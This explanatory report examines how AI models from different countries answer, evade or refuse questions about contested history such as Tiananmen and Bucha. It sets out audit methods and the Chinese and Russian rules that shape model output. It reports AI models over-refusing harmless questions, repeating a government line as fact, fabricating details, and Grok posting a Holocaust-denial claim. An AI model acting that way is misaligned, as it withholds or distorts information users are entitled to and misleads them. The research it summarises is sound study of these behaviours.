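# How AI models from different countries answer or refuse questions about contested political history

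## What counts as a refusal and where it arises

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions written in ordinary language. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text and usually offer them to the public as chat applications, such as ChatGPT from the American company OpenAI and the DeepSeek app from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many people now use these applications to look up history. Models from China, Russia, the United States and Europe give different answers to the same questions about massacres, disputed territory and events that a government censors, and some give no answer. Researchers measure these differences with audits, which put a fixed set of questions to one or more models and score the responses.

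A model asked "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" can say directly that Chinese troops opened fire to end student-led protests and that many people died. It can also refuse, evade the question, recite the government's position or state something false.

### Four kinds of response

A refusal is a response that declines to answer, whether by an apology, an error message or an empty reply. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek's R1 replied "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" when asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the centre of the 1989 protests. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, sort refusals by form. In an error refusal, the software reports an error and returns no text. A canned refusal is a preset message, which the researchers recognise because the same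 wording appears in reply to clearly different questions. In a generated refusal, the model composes the wording, so it varies. An apology followed by a real answer does not count as a refusal, a rule that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include in their grading instructions in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*.

An evasion responds to the question but leaves out the central fact or changes the subject. For example, a response to the 4 June question might give only the size of the square and a list of the buildings around it. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe asking a Chinese model about the government's internet censorship. The response included the claim that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system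 that blocks foreign websites in China. Evasions are harder to count than refusals because someone must first decide which fact is central. Pan and Xu write down the key components of a correct answer to each question. Noels and colleagues compare models' answers and count a fact as omitted from one if a large enough share of the others mention it. This takes much less work, but it cannot catch a fact that most models leave out.

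An official-line answer is a full answer that repeats a government's position as settled fact. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". A response that attributes this view to Beijing is not an official-line answer. Yang and colleagues use a slightly wider category, "state-aligned framing". They compare each response with a list of facts that a faithful answer should contain. A response counts as state-aligned if it favours the government against the documented record, even if it also includes accurate facts. Agreeing with the government does not make a response state-aligned if it keeps to the listed facts.

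A fabrication is a false statement given in place of a known fact. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, "a Japanese scientist".

The categories sometimes overlap. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the "Tank Man" photograph, in which one man stands in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in June 1989, as "a military parade". This description is false and also suits the government, so they score each response separately for refusal, accuracy and framing. Other researchers define the categories differently. Naseh and colleagues count R1's Taiwan answer as censorship alongside its outright refusals, while Pan and Xu reserve "refusal" for an empty reply or a stated inability to answer. Percentages from different audits may therefore describe quite different behaviour.

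### The killings in Beijing and in Bucha

Nobody can grade an answer as evasive or false without a record to compare it with. Two events come up repeatedly in the tests.

Chinese troops opened fire on and around Tiananmen Square to end student-led pro-democracy protests, according to Internazionale's *China, US clash over Tiananmen anniversary; Taiwan says face up to history* (2026). The number of dead remains unknown. The official count is 241, including soldiers, and other estimates range from several hundred to more than 2,000. On the anniversary in 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the government had long since reached "a clear conclusion" about the "political turmoil" of the late 1980s, according to Euronews (2026), which adds that China censors discussion of the events on the mainland. The ministry's English transcript of that day's briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson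 Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), contains no exchange about Tiananmen.

Bucha is a town near Kyiv that Russian troops controlled from 5 to 30 March 2022. In *Killings of Civilians* (2022), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) documented the killing of 73 civilians there, attributed the killings to Russian armed forces and was still checking another 105 reported deaths. Its staff visited the area, interviewed witnesses and compared their accounts with forensic and other records. The European Court of Human Rights found that, in Ukraine as a whole, Russian forces and authorities had engaged in a pattern of violations that included summary executions of civilians (*The Court holds Russia accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses*, 2025). Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) counts about 1,700 civilians killed in the wider Bucha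 district. Russia denies responsibility. In *On Ukraine* (2026), Polyanskiy, its representative at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, called the events "a cynical staged event" and demanded a list of the victims' names.

Beijing says little about 1989 and keeps the subject out of public discussion, so a model has hardly any approved account to repeat and seems more likely to refuse or evade. Moscow, by contrast, has a detailed competing account of Bucha, which a model could repeat at length. Pan and Xu make a similar distinction within China. The authorities suppress some subjects entirely, such as protests and dissidents. On others, such as Taiwan, they allow discussion and suppress only the views that depart from their own.

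### Three places where a response takes shape

Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, and the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the text rarely mentions an event, the model will have little to say about it. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much of the material on protests and other collective action from the Chinese-language text that developers train on. A model can inherit that gap without anyone at the company choosing to leave the material out. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call the result "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. It can affect any developer who trains on such text, in any country. A company can also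 deliberately remove material before training, but the amount of text makes it practically impossible to remove everything.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, describe the usual two steps. The developer first trains the model on examples of how to follow instructions, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the responses it prefers, which makes them more frequent. This is how a model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. The same technique can teach it to decline a question about 1989, or to answer a question about Taiwan with a set text. The facts from pre-training may well remain in the weights, but post-training changes which response is likely. Because a model picks its words partly at random, a learned refusal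 can appear on one attempt and not on the next.

A service filter is software outside the model that blocks a question or deletes an answer without changing the model's weights. Ablove and colleagues distinguish filters on the user's question, on the web pages the service looks up and on the finished answer. Companies have reason to add filters because trained refusals are unreliable, and a company under binding content rules, as in China, needs something more dependable. A filter on the answer can act after the user has seen some of the text, because chat services display text while the model is still producing it. Fortune (2025) observed the DeepSeek app display information about the Tiananmen massacre and then replace it with an apology.

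The form of a refusal can suggest where it came from. Noels and colleagues treat error messages and canned replies as signs of a filter, and generated refusals as signs of post-training. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it can fail because a model can also learn in post-training to repeat a stock sentence word for word.

### The app, the programming interface and one's own computer

The same model can therefore behave differently depending on how a person accesses it. In its own app, the company that made the model can add web search, filters and hidden instructions that come before the user's question.

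A programming interface lets other software send text to the company's servers and receive the response. Researchers like it because they can ask thousands of questions automatically. The company still runs the model and can still filter, but the settings may differ from those in its app. For example, Noels and colleagues could switch off most of the safety filters on Google's Gemini through the interface. App users cannot do this, so the researchers ran their questions again with the default filters on. Pan and Xu, who also used programming interfaces, warn that such tests can miss what ordinary users meet, such as a service that shuts down a whole conversation.

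The third possibility exists only for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. A copy running on a person's own computer doesn't pass through the maker's filter, so if an unaltered copy still refuses, the cause lies in the weights, and therefore in pre-training or post-training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that every copy of a model carries the restrictions in its weights, whereas restrictions in a service apply only there.

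Comparisons between the DeepSeek app and a model run on a home computer need care, because two different models can share a name. The full R1 is too large for an ordinary laptop, so many people run a "distillation", a smaller model trained by its developer on the larger one's outputs. When Fortune compared the app with distillations of R1 on a local machine, both the filter and the model were different, so the comparison cannot show which of them affected the answers.

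### Origin, language and ignorance

Model origin is the country whose law governs the developer, and prompt language is the language of the question. They are easy to confuse because people tend to question Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English. But a model draws more heavily on what it learned from Chinese text when the question is in Chinese, whoever built it. Auditors who question a Chinese model in Chinese and an American model in English therefore cannot tell whether origin or language produced the result.

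The remedy is to put every question to every model in both languages. Yang and colleagues do this, and then estimate the two effects together with an equation of this form:

log-odds of state-aligned framing = α + γ × (question in Chinese) + δ × (model from China) + τ

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 if it is false. γ is the shift in log-odds associated with asking in Chinese when the model's origin stays the same, and δ is the shift associated with Chinese origin when the language stays the same. The remaining terms are a baseline, α, and an adjustment for the type of task, τ. In this equation, the language shift is the same size for Chinese and foreign models, so the researchers also fit a version in which it can differ.

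Even a clean estimate of δ does not isolate the effect of the law. Liu and colleagues note that a model's country of origin combines the effects of regulation with those of training data, model design and the developer's own post-training choices.

A model may say nothing useful about an event out of ignorance rather than refusal, because its training text barely covered it, and models with sparse knowledge often invent details. Pan and Xu count a completely inaccurate answer as a signal of censorship, though they concede that it can also come from a lack of training data. Noels and colleagues don't count invented answers as refusals, because they think a company is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. The second approach is more cautious, but it would also exclude the "Japanese scientist" answer about Liu Xiaobo, whatever its cause.

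One way to rule out ignorance is to look for the missing fact elsewhere in the model's output. Some models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two. If the reasoning mentions the shootings and the answer leaves them out, ignorance cannot explain the omission. This method fails when there is no reasoning to inspect, and Naseh and colleagues identify R1's censored responses partly by their missing reasoning. A simpler check is to ask again in another language. Censorship can also cause ignorance, since a model may lack information about an event because censors had already removed it from its training text.

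### Why a refusal does not prove censorship

Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and this training can also make them refuse political ones. A request for help in hacking a Chinese ministry concerns Chinese politics, but American models would decline it too. Naseh and colleagues therefore call a refusal "global" if the model under test and a set of reference models all decline, and "local" if only the model under test does. The distinction is useful, but their reference models all come from American companies, so "global" means only that those companies' models decline too. A local refusal may follow from a law or from a company's own wish to avoid trouble, and the comparison can't show which.

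Some models also decline questions that their developer's own rules allow, which is called over-refusal. Pan and Xu seem to have found an example when DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for any refusal of a harmless question. By that definition, a Chinese model that declines the 4 June question over-refuses even if its developer intended the refusal.

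Missing knowledge can also look like a refusal. One of the generated refusals that Noels and colleagues print begins, "Unfortunately, I do not have access to actual data on people." Pan and Xu detect refusals by searching short responses for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I do not know", so a model that truthfully said it did not know something could be counted as refusing.

Changing one thing about the request gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues keep the requested activity the same but move it from China to a foreign democracy or an invented place. General caution would not explain a difference in how a model responds to these versions. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* masks the political content of a request and checks whether models refuse less often. Pan and Xu compare sensitive questions about China with less sensitive ones. A general shortage of data or skill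 should be just as evident in the answers to the less sensitive questions.

Tests like these can show that a restriction follows political lines. Whether that counts as censorship depends partly on the definition. Pan and Xu reserve the word for restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. Noels and colleagues don't require intent, because an outsider often cannot establish it from a model's responses. Under Pan and Xu's definition, showing censorship requires evidence from outside the model, starting with the rules that bind its developer.

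## What Chinese rules require of a model

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English text under the same title (2023). The Measures set general duties. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, turns many of them into tests with sample sizes and pass marks.

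### The Interim Measures

Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve official values that include patriotism and harmony. The article also lists content that Chinese law prohibits, including material that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity, promotes ethnic hatred, spreads "fake and harmful information" or harms "the nation's image".

Some of these categories could cover accurate statements about history. An official could argue that a true account of soldiers shooting protesters harms the nation's image, and the Measures contain no exception for true statements. The same article requires providers to make their services more accurate and reliable, but there is no rule for when accuracy conflicts with the prohibitions. Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions the 1989 protests or any other historical event, so each company has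 to decide which questions are risky to answer.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the model's output as a producer of online content, much as a publisher is responsible for an article. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop or remove it, report it to the authorities and correct the fault that produced it, for example by training the model further.

Under Article 19, inspectors can ask a company to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue warnings and order corrections, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

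### Services outside mainland China

Article 2 limits the Measures to generative AI services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a service that a company offers only outside the mainland. It also exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft was broader and applied to anyone who "develops and uses" such products to serve the public in China, even indirectly. The final version dropped "develops" and covers only direct providers.

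A Chinese company could therefore train one model for its mainland chatbot and a less restricted one for customers in Brazil, and the Measures would apply only to the first. Other Chinese laws might still apply to the second. But maintaining two models costs more than one, so a company has a reason to offer the same model everywhere, even where the Measures do not apply.

The rules apply to foreign companies that serve the mainland public. If a service from abroad does not comply, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other authorities take "technical measures" against it, which presumably include blocking.

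### Filing a model with the regulator

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, but a chatbot that anyone can ask about current affairs seems to fit it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes two routes for filing or registering a generative AI service in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of services that completed the process in September and October 2026. A company with its own model files it with the national CAC. A company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed, such as a travel app with a chat window, registers with the local CAC branch. In both cases, the app must show users the name of the model and its filing or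 registration number.

The number of completed filings has grown quickly, passing 700 by December 2025, according to state news agency Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). By 30 June 2026 there were 988 filed services and 598 registered applications, according to technology news site TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*. Four months later the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 services and 955 applications. These totals cover only successful cases, and the regulator's notice doesn't include the number of companies that were turned down or gave up.

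The clearest account of what a company had to submit is a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, the predecessor of the current standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Under it, a company tests its own model or hires someone to do so, then records whether the model meets each requirement. If it does the testing itself, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for legal compliance all sign the report. A company that misses a requirement may explain why and describe how it plans to comply, and its overall result is then "partially met". The document does not state whether the CAC accepts a partial result.

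The regulator also seems to look for content that supports the party's message. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, mentions "positive energy" content mechanisms among Chinese requirements, alongside controls on prohibited or sensitive content. "Positive energy" is an official phrase for uplifting material of this kind.

### The national standard

GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates. The website Tech Jacks Solutions lists it as one of three recommended AI standards from 2025, alongside a mandatory one on labelling AI-generated content. But its introduction, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), gives filing and registration as one of the standard's uses, so a company that needs the CAC's acceptance has good reason to follow it.

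Several of the companies that must pass the tests helped write them. The drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, iFlytek, DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek was not a drafter in 2024.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of core socialist values, and they largely repeat the prohibitions in Article 4. One is "harming the national image".
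- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief or region.
- Five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement.
- Seven concern harm to other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

Most of these would look familiar to a company anywhere. Political history falls under the first group. The standard sets higher minimum numbers of keywords for that group's testing material than for any other group's.

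The 2025 version keeps the pass marks of 2024 but drops some of the more openly political clauses. It no longer requires companies to check what users type in order to steer the model towards "positive" content. It also no longer bars them from training on information that China's internet rules block, or from building a service on another company's model unless that company has filed it. These changes may matter less than they seem to, because the registration route still presupposes a filed model and the prohibitions in Article 4 have not changed.

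### Limits on training text

The standard covers all three stages that shape a model's response, beginning with pre-training. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection, using the same limit.

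Suppose a company samples 1,000 pages from a foreign news site and its checkers mark 51 of them as harmful to the national image. Because that is more than 5 percent, the company must reject the whole site, including unrelated pages about football and the weather. If the checkers mark 50, the company may collect from the site but must filter out the offending pages.

The filtered data must then pass two checks. In the first, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be clean. In the second, software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

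Part of this work relies on a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which the company should update at least once a week. Each of the eight risks in the first group needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine discrimination risks needs at least 100. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides what most of the library contains. The company can also use the same kind of list to filter users' questions. Models that run on a phone need a keyword check on the device, updated whenever the phone is online.

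Keyword lists cannot distinguish a denial of an event from a documented account of it, since both contain the same names and dates. The standard also allows trained classifiers and human checks, which could distinguish them, but it does not require companies to keep accurate accounts of sensitive events.

### Testing the answers

The company also writes the test questions for its own model. It needs a general bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to bring out any of the 31 risks, a bank of at least 500 that the model must refuse, and one of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The test procedure is in an appendix to the standard, in the same CSET translation.

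| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Errors allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Must-refuse questions | 500 | 300 | Refusals to at least 95% | 15 |
| Must-answer questions | 500 | 300 | Refusals to at most 5% | 15 |

The content test takes place twice, once with human graders and once with software, and the model must reach 90 percent both times.

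A company using the smallest permitted samples would pass all three tests if its model gave 940 clean answers to the 1,000 general questions in each round, refused 288 of the 300 must-refuse questions and wrongly refused 12 of the 300 must-answer questions. If the model wrongly refused 16 of the must-answer questions (5.3 percent), the company would have to record the model's output as non-compliant, regardless of its results on the other tests.

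A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the first two tests, because a refusal contains no forbidden content, but it would fail the third by wrongly refusing all 300 questions. A model that answered every question would fail the second test, even if every answer were harmless.

The must-answer bank has to include at least 20 questions on each of 13 topics: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs" (people the state honours for having died for the country), as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company therefore cannot teach its model to avoid Chinese history and politics altogether.

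The protection for any single topic is weak, however, because the 5 percent limit applies to the whole sample. Suppose the bank has 500 questions, 20 of them about history, and the model refuses all 20 but nothing else. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the history questions, which is under the limit of 15 refusals, and the model would pass about 95 percent of the time. It could not pass this often if it refused every question on two or three topics of that size.

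### Why silence is not enough

The standard's main text limits refusals more strictly than the test does. Under section 5.2(d), a model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy content, and "all other questions shall be answered". On an ordinary reading, "What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989?" is neither extreme nor an attempt to induce such content, so the model should answer it. But the answer must also avoid the 31 risks, and graders could mark down a full account of the killings for harming the national image.

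This leaves a developer with few safe choices. An answer that follows the official line satisfies both demands. An evasion probably does too, because the standard does not define "refusal" and a response about the size of the square is still an answer. The rules therefore push a model towards approved answers as well as silence. CSET's introduction to the 2024 document similarly describes some of the listed risks as guidelines on how to answer questions about Chinese history and the political system.

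The accuracy requirement does little to counter censorship. Companies must bring the model's statements closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is a reasonable proxy for the truth in chemistry, but the mainstream perception of an event that the state has kept out of schools and newspapers for decades may itself be a result of censorship.

A developer can still choose to have its model refuse. It writes both question banks itself, and it could classify any question about 1989 as one that obviously induces illegal content and put it in the must-refuse bank. DeepSeek's R1, which declined to discuss Tiananmen Square in the opening example, came out in January 2025, when the 2024 document already contained the same rule on refusals and the same pass marks. We therefore can't predict from the text of the rules how a given model will respond to a given question, and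 researchers have to test the models and count the responses to find out.

The rules help explain why restrictions are built into the models themselves. The 90 percent mark applies to a model's direct output, before any other processing. A service filter that deletes bad answers cannot help a company reach it, so the company has to change the model. The standard suggests writing a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and training on examples that staff have labelled for safety. These changes are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets them, even where the Measures do not apply.

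### What is known about enforcement

In its preface to the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete hard and release new models often. The published record of enforcement consists mostly of totals from the CAC's campaigns.

The 2025 campaign began in April, and its first phase had six targets. According to the National Law Review, the first target covered AI products whose makers had not filed or registered a model, as well as "one-click undressing" apps. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal or harmful content and closed more than 3,700 accounts. It describes the campaign's aims as stopping face-swapping and voice-cloning abuses and getting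 companies to label AI-generated content, and does not mention answers to political questions.

There are a few reports of action against companies that skipped the required assessment. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that in Shanghai, the CAC found several generative AI platforms that had skipped it and then produced pornography, violence and other illegal content. Some had to suspend their services while the regulator reviewed them.

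The 2026 campaign paid more attention to the models themselves. It began on 30 April, and the listed targets of its first phase included unfiled models, inadequate security review and unsafe training data, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). In July the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open-source datasets (Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026). That is about four times as many products as in the comparable 2025 report, but the total includes websites, apps and AI agents of every kind, and the CAC does not give a separate count of unfiled models.

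The same announcement describes what individual companies did. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. Zhipu, another large developer, built a model to review conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns. DeepSeek began checking for manipulated samples when it collects data. Officials in Zhejiang province, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, ordered companies to make their systems better at judging meaning and to retest them frequently. Huawei began checking whether AI apps in its app store had completed their filing, so it can now catch an unfiled app before any official looks at it.

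The second phase dealt mainly with what people publish using AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts. It credits the companies behind four of the best-known chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, with strictly reviewing training text and limiting output. The CAC also published seven groups of typical cases, including altered versions of classic novels, fake disaster footage, celebrity impersonation and sexual content from AI agents.

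Other changes in 2026 extended the system to new kinds of product. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun, mentions new measures on services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, one was of this kind and three run on phones. The Cyberspace Administration of China still cited the 2023 Measures as the basis for all of these filings.

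None of the seven groups of cases involves a chatbot's answer about political history. Companies may catch such answers before the regulator sees them, or the regulator may prefer not to publicise a case that would draw attention to the event.

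## Rules on political history in Russia, Europe, India and the United States

China requires companies to clear their models with the regulator before offering them to the public. Russia is building a narrower approval system for developers who want state support. Russian criminal law already limits what a company can safely let a chatbot state about the war in Ukraine or the Second World War. Germany and France prohibit Holocaust denial. India and Turkey mostly rely on older laws about borders and insults, and the United States sets conditions for the models its government buys.

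### Russia's AI law

On 26 July 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which supports and regulates the development of AI. The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so it includes nearly every well-known chatbot. A developer can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for its model.

Both have the same basic conditions, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. The developer must be a Russian company controlled by the state or by a Russian citizen with no other citizenship. It must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. An official check must also confirm that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

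The two categories differ in how much foreign material they allow. For a sovereign model, a Russian company must carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign open-source components, as long as the Russian developer determines and can change its essential characteristics. A company that downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and trained it further on Russian text could therefore apply for national but not sovereign status. Such a model might keep some Chinese restrictions in its weights and acquire Russian ones. An official from the digital ministry named YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, and GigaChat, from the bank Sber, as examples of the two categories, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026).

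A presidential decree of November 2022 lists Russia's official traditional values, including patriotism, mercy, justice and "historical memory" (OrthoChristian, *Russian president decrees national strategy for strengthening traditional values*). An earlier draft, translated in MEMRI's *Russia Publishes Draft Decree On 'Public Policy'* (2022), gave the state the task of protecting historical memory "from falsification". The final decree warns that Russia's enemies are distorting "historical truth", according to The Moscow Times (2022). A developer cannot work out from such general phrases how its model should answer a question about 1939 or 2022, so a great deal depends on the test.

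The digital ministry published draft rules for the test in November 2026. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), the developer would disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, show that its servers are in Russia and give the examiners unlimited access through a programming interface. The examiners, from the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would then give the model a set of tasks and compare its responses with reference data. They could use other AI models as graders.

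If the model passes, the developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and consults the security agencies. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters approved models in a public register (Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026)).

Whoever writes the reference data will have considerable power over what an approved model can say. If the reference answer on Bucha followed the Russian government's account, a model that gave the UN's findings could lose marks for accuracy. Under the draft, the examiners would publish the tasks and update them at most once a year. Developers could train their models to pass those questions, but outsiders could also see which historical topics the state chose to test. In China, by contrast, each company writes its own test questions.

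The check is voluntary, and passing it gives a developer access to state support and government contracts (BFM.ru, *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*, 2026). Approved models also get a copyright exemption for their training material. The law does not ban foreign models, but the government can reserve some uses for approved ones, probably starting with state information systems (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). The law provides for liability, but the authorities have not yet set specific penalties (Association of European Businesses, *Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026). For now, a developer can skip the check and still release its model, but it loses money and customers.

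The conditions for the two statuses take effect on 1 March 2027, so they cannot explain how Russian models answered questions before then. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants on 2 December 2026 that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly. He estimated that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

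### Russian laws on the army and the Second World War

Russian developers already had reasons to be careful. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about the armed forces. Richter, of Comenius University in Bratislava, noted at the time that the basic maximum penalty was three years in prison, with 10 to 15 years for grave cases. The basic maximum is now five years, according to *War censorship laws*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

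"Discrediting" the army is a separate offence, even if the statement is not false. A first offence usually leads to a fine of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles for a person, or 300,000 to 500,000 (about €3,000 to €5,000) for a company. A second offence within a year can lead to up to seven years in prison. In May 2023 the Constitutional Court rejected complaints against the ban as inadmissible, according to Richter's *Resolution of the Constitutional Court on the ban on "discrediting the Army"* (2023).

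The EUAA reports that administrative cases fell from nearly 4,500 in 2022 to around 1,800 in 2024. Individual sentences can still be severe. A 68-year-old paediatrician received five years after a patient's mother accused her of making anti-war remarks during an appointment. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a YouTube broadcast about the killings in Bucha. A chatbot that gave a Russian user the UN human rights office's findings on Bucha would be making a statement similar to Yashin's.

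It is less clear whom a prosecutor would charge. Article 207.3, on false information, requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, and a developer may not have known what its model would write. A company could be more exposed to the fine for discrediting the army, which does not require a false statement. A cautious developer can avoid both risks by having its model refuse, evade the question or repeat the defence ministry's account.

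Russia's law on the "rehabilitation of Nazism" restricts statements about the Second World War. According to *Extraordinary fascism* (2025), a report by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, the law prohibits denying facts in the verdict of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the war, and approving of the crimes in that verdict. It also covers deliberately false information about the Soviet Union's wartime activities, and disrespect for military holidays and symbols. Since 2022, another rule has prohibited equating the Soviet leadership with that of Nazi Germany or denying the Soviet people's "decisive role" in Germany's defeat.

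OVD-Info found 212 prosecutions under the Nazism article since 2022. Many had little to do with historical claims. At least 89 people faced charges involving war memorials, for acts such as lighting a cigarette from an eternal flame. The cases from 2015 to 2019 are more relevant to chatbots because Russian courts convicted 25 people, mostly for mentioning Soviet crimes, doubting the official version of the war or comparing it with current events. They acquitted only one person, Roman Yushkov, who had denied the Holocaust.

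In one of the convictions, a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin 200,000 roubles in 2016 for reposting an article that said the Soviet Union and Germany jointly attacked Poland in September 1939. Germany invaded on 1 September and the Soviet Union on 17 September, under a secret agreement to divide the country. A model asked who invaded Poland in 1939 would have to mention both invasions to answer accurately, and its developer might reasonably worry about the legal consequences.

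### Holocaust denial in Germany and France

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for publicly approving of, denying or playing down Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 punishes public denial of the Nazi crimes against humanity tried by the Nuremberg tribunal with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Several other European countries passed similar laws, and in 2008 the EU adopted a Framework Decision that requires all its members to criminalise denial of the Holocaust and other genocides, as OVD-Info notes.

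These laws are older than chatbots, and France has become an early test of how they apply to them. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted in French on the social network X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus rather than mass killing. Holocaust deniers have made this claim for decades. A later post from Grok's account acknowledged the error. The Paris prosecutor's office added the statements to an investigation of X that it had opened over the platform's algorithms. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. The suspected offences included denial of crimes against humanity and several involving sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse. No court had yet decided whether a company can be guilty of denial because of what its chatbot wrote.

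The question is difficult because both countries' laws were written for human speakers. Prosecutors in Germany must prove intent, and xAI could argue that nobody at the company meant to publish the claim. Where the text appears also matters, because Grok's posts on X were visible to anyone, but the same sentence in a private chat might not count as a public statement.

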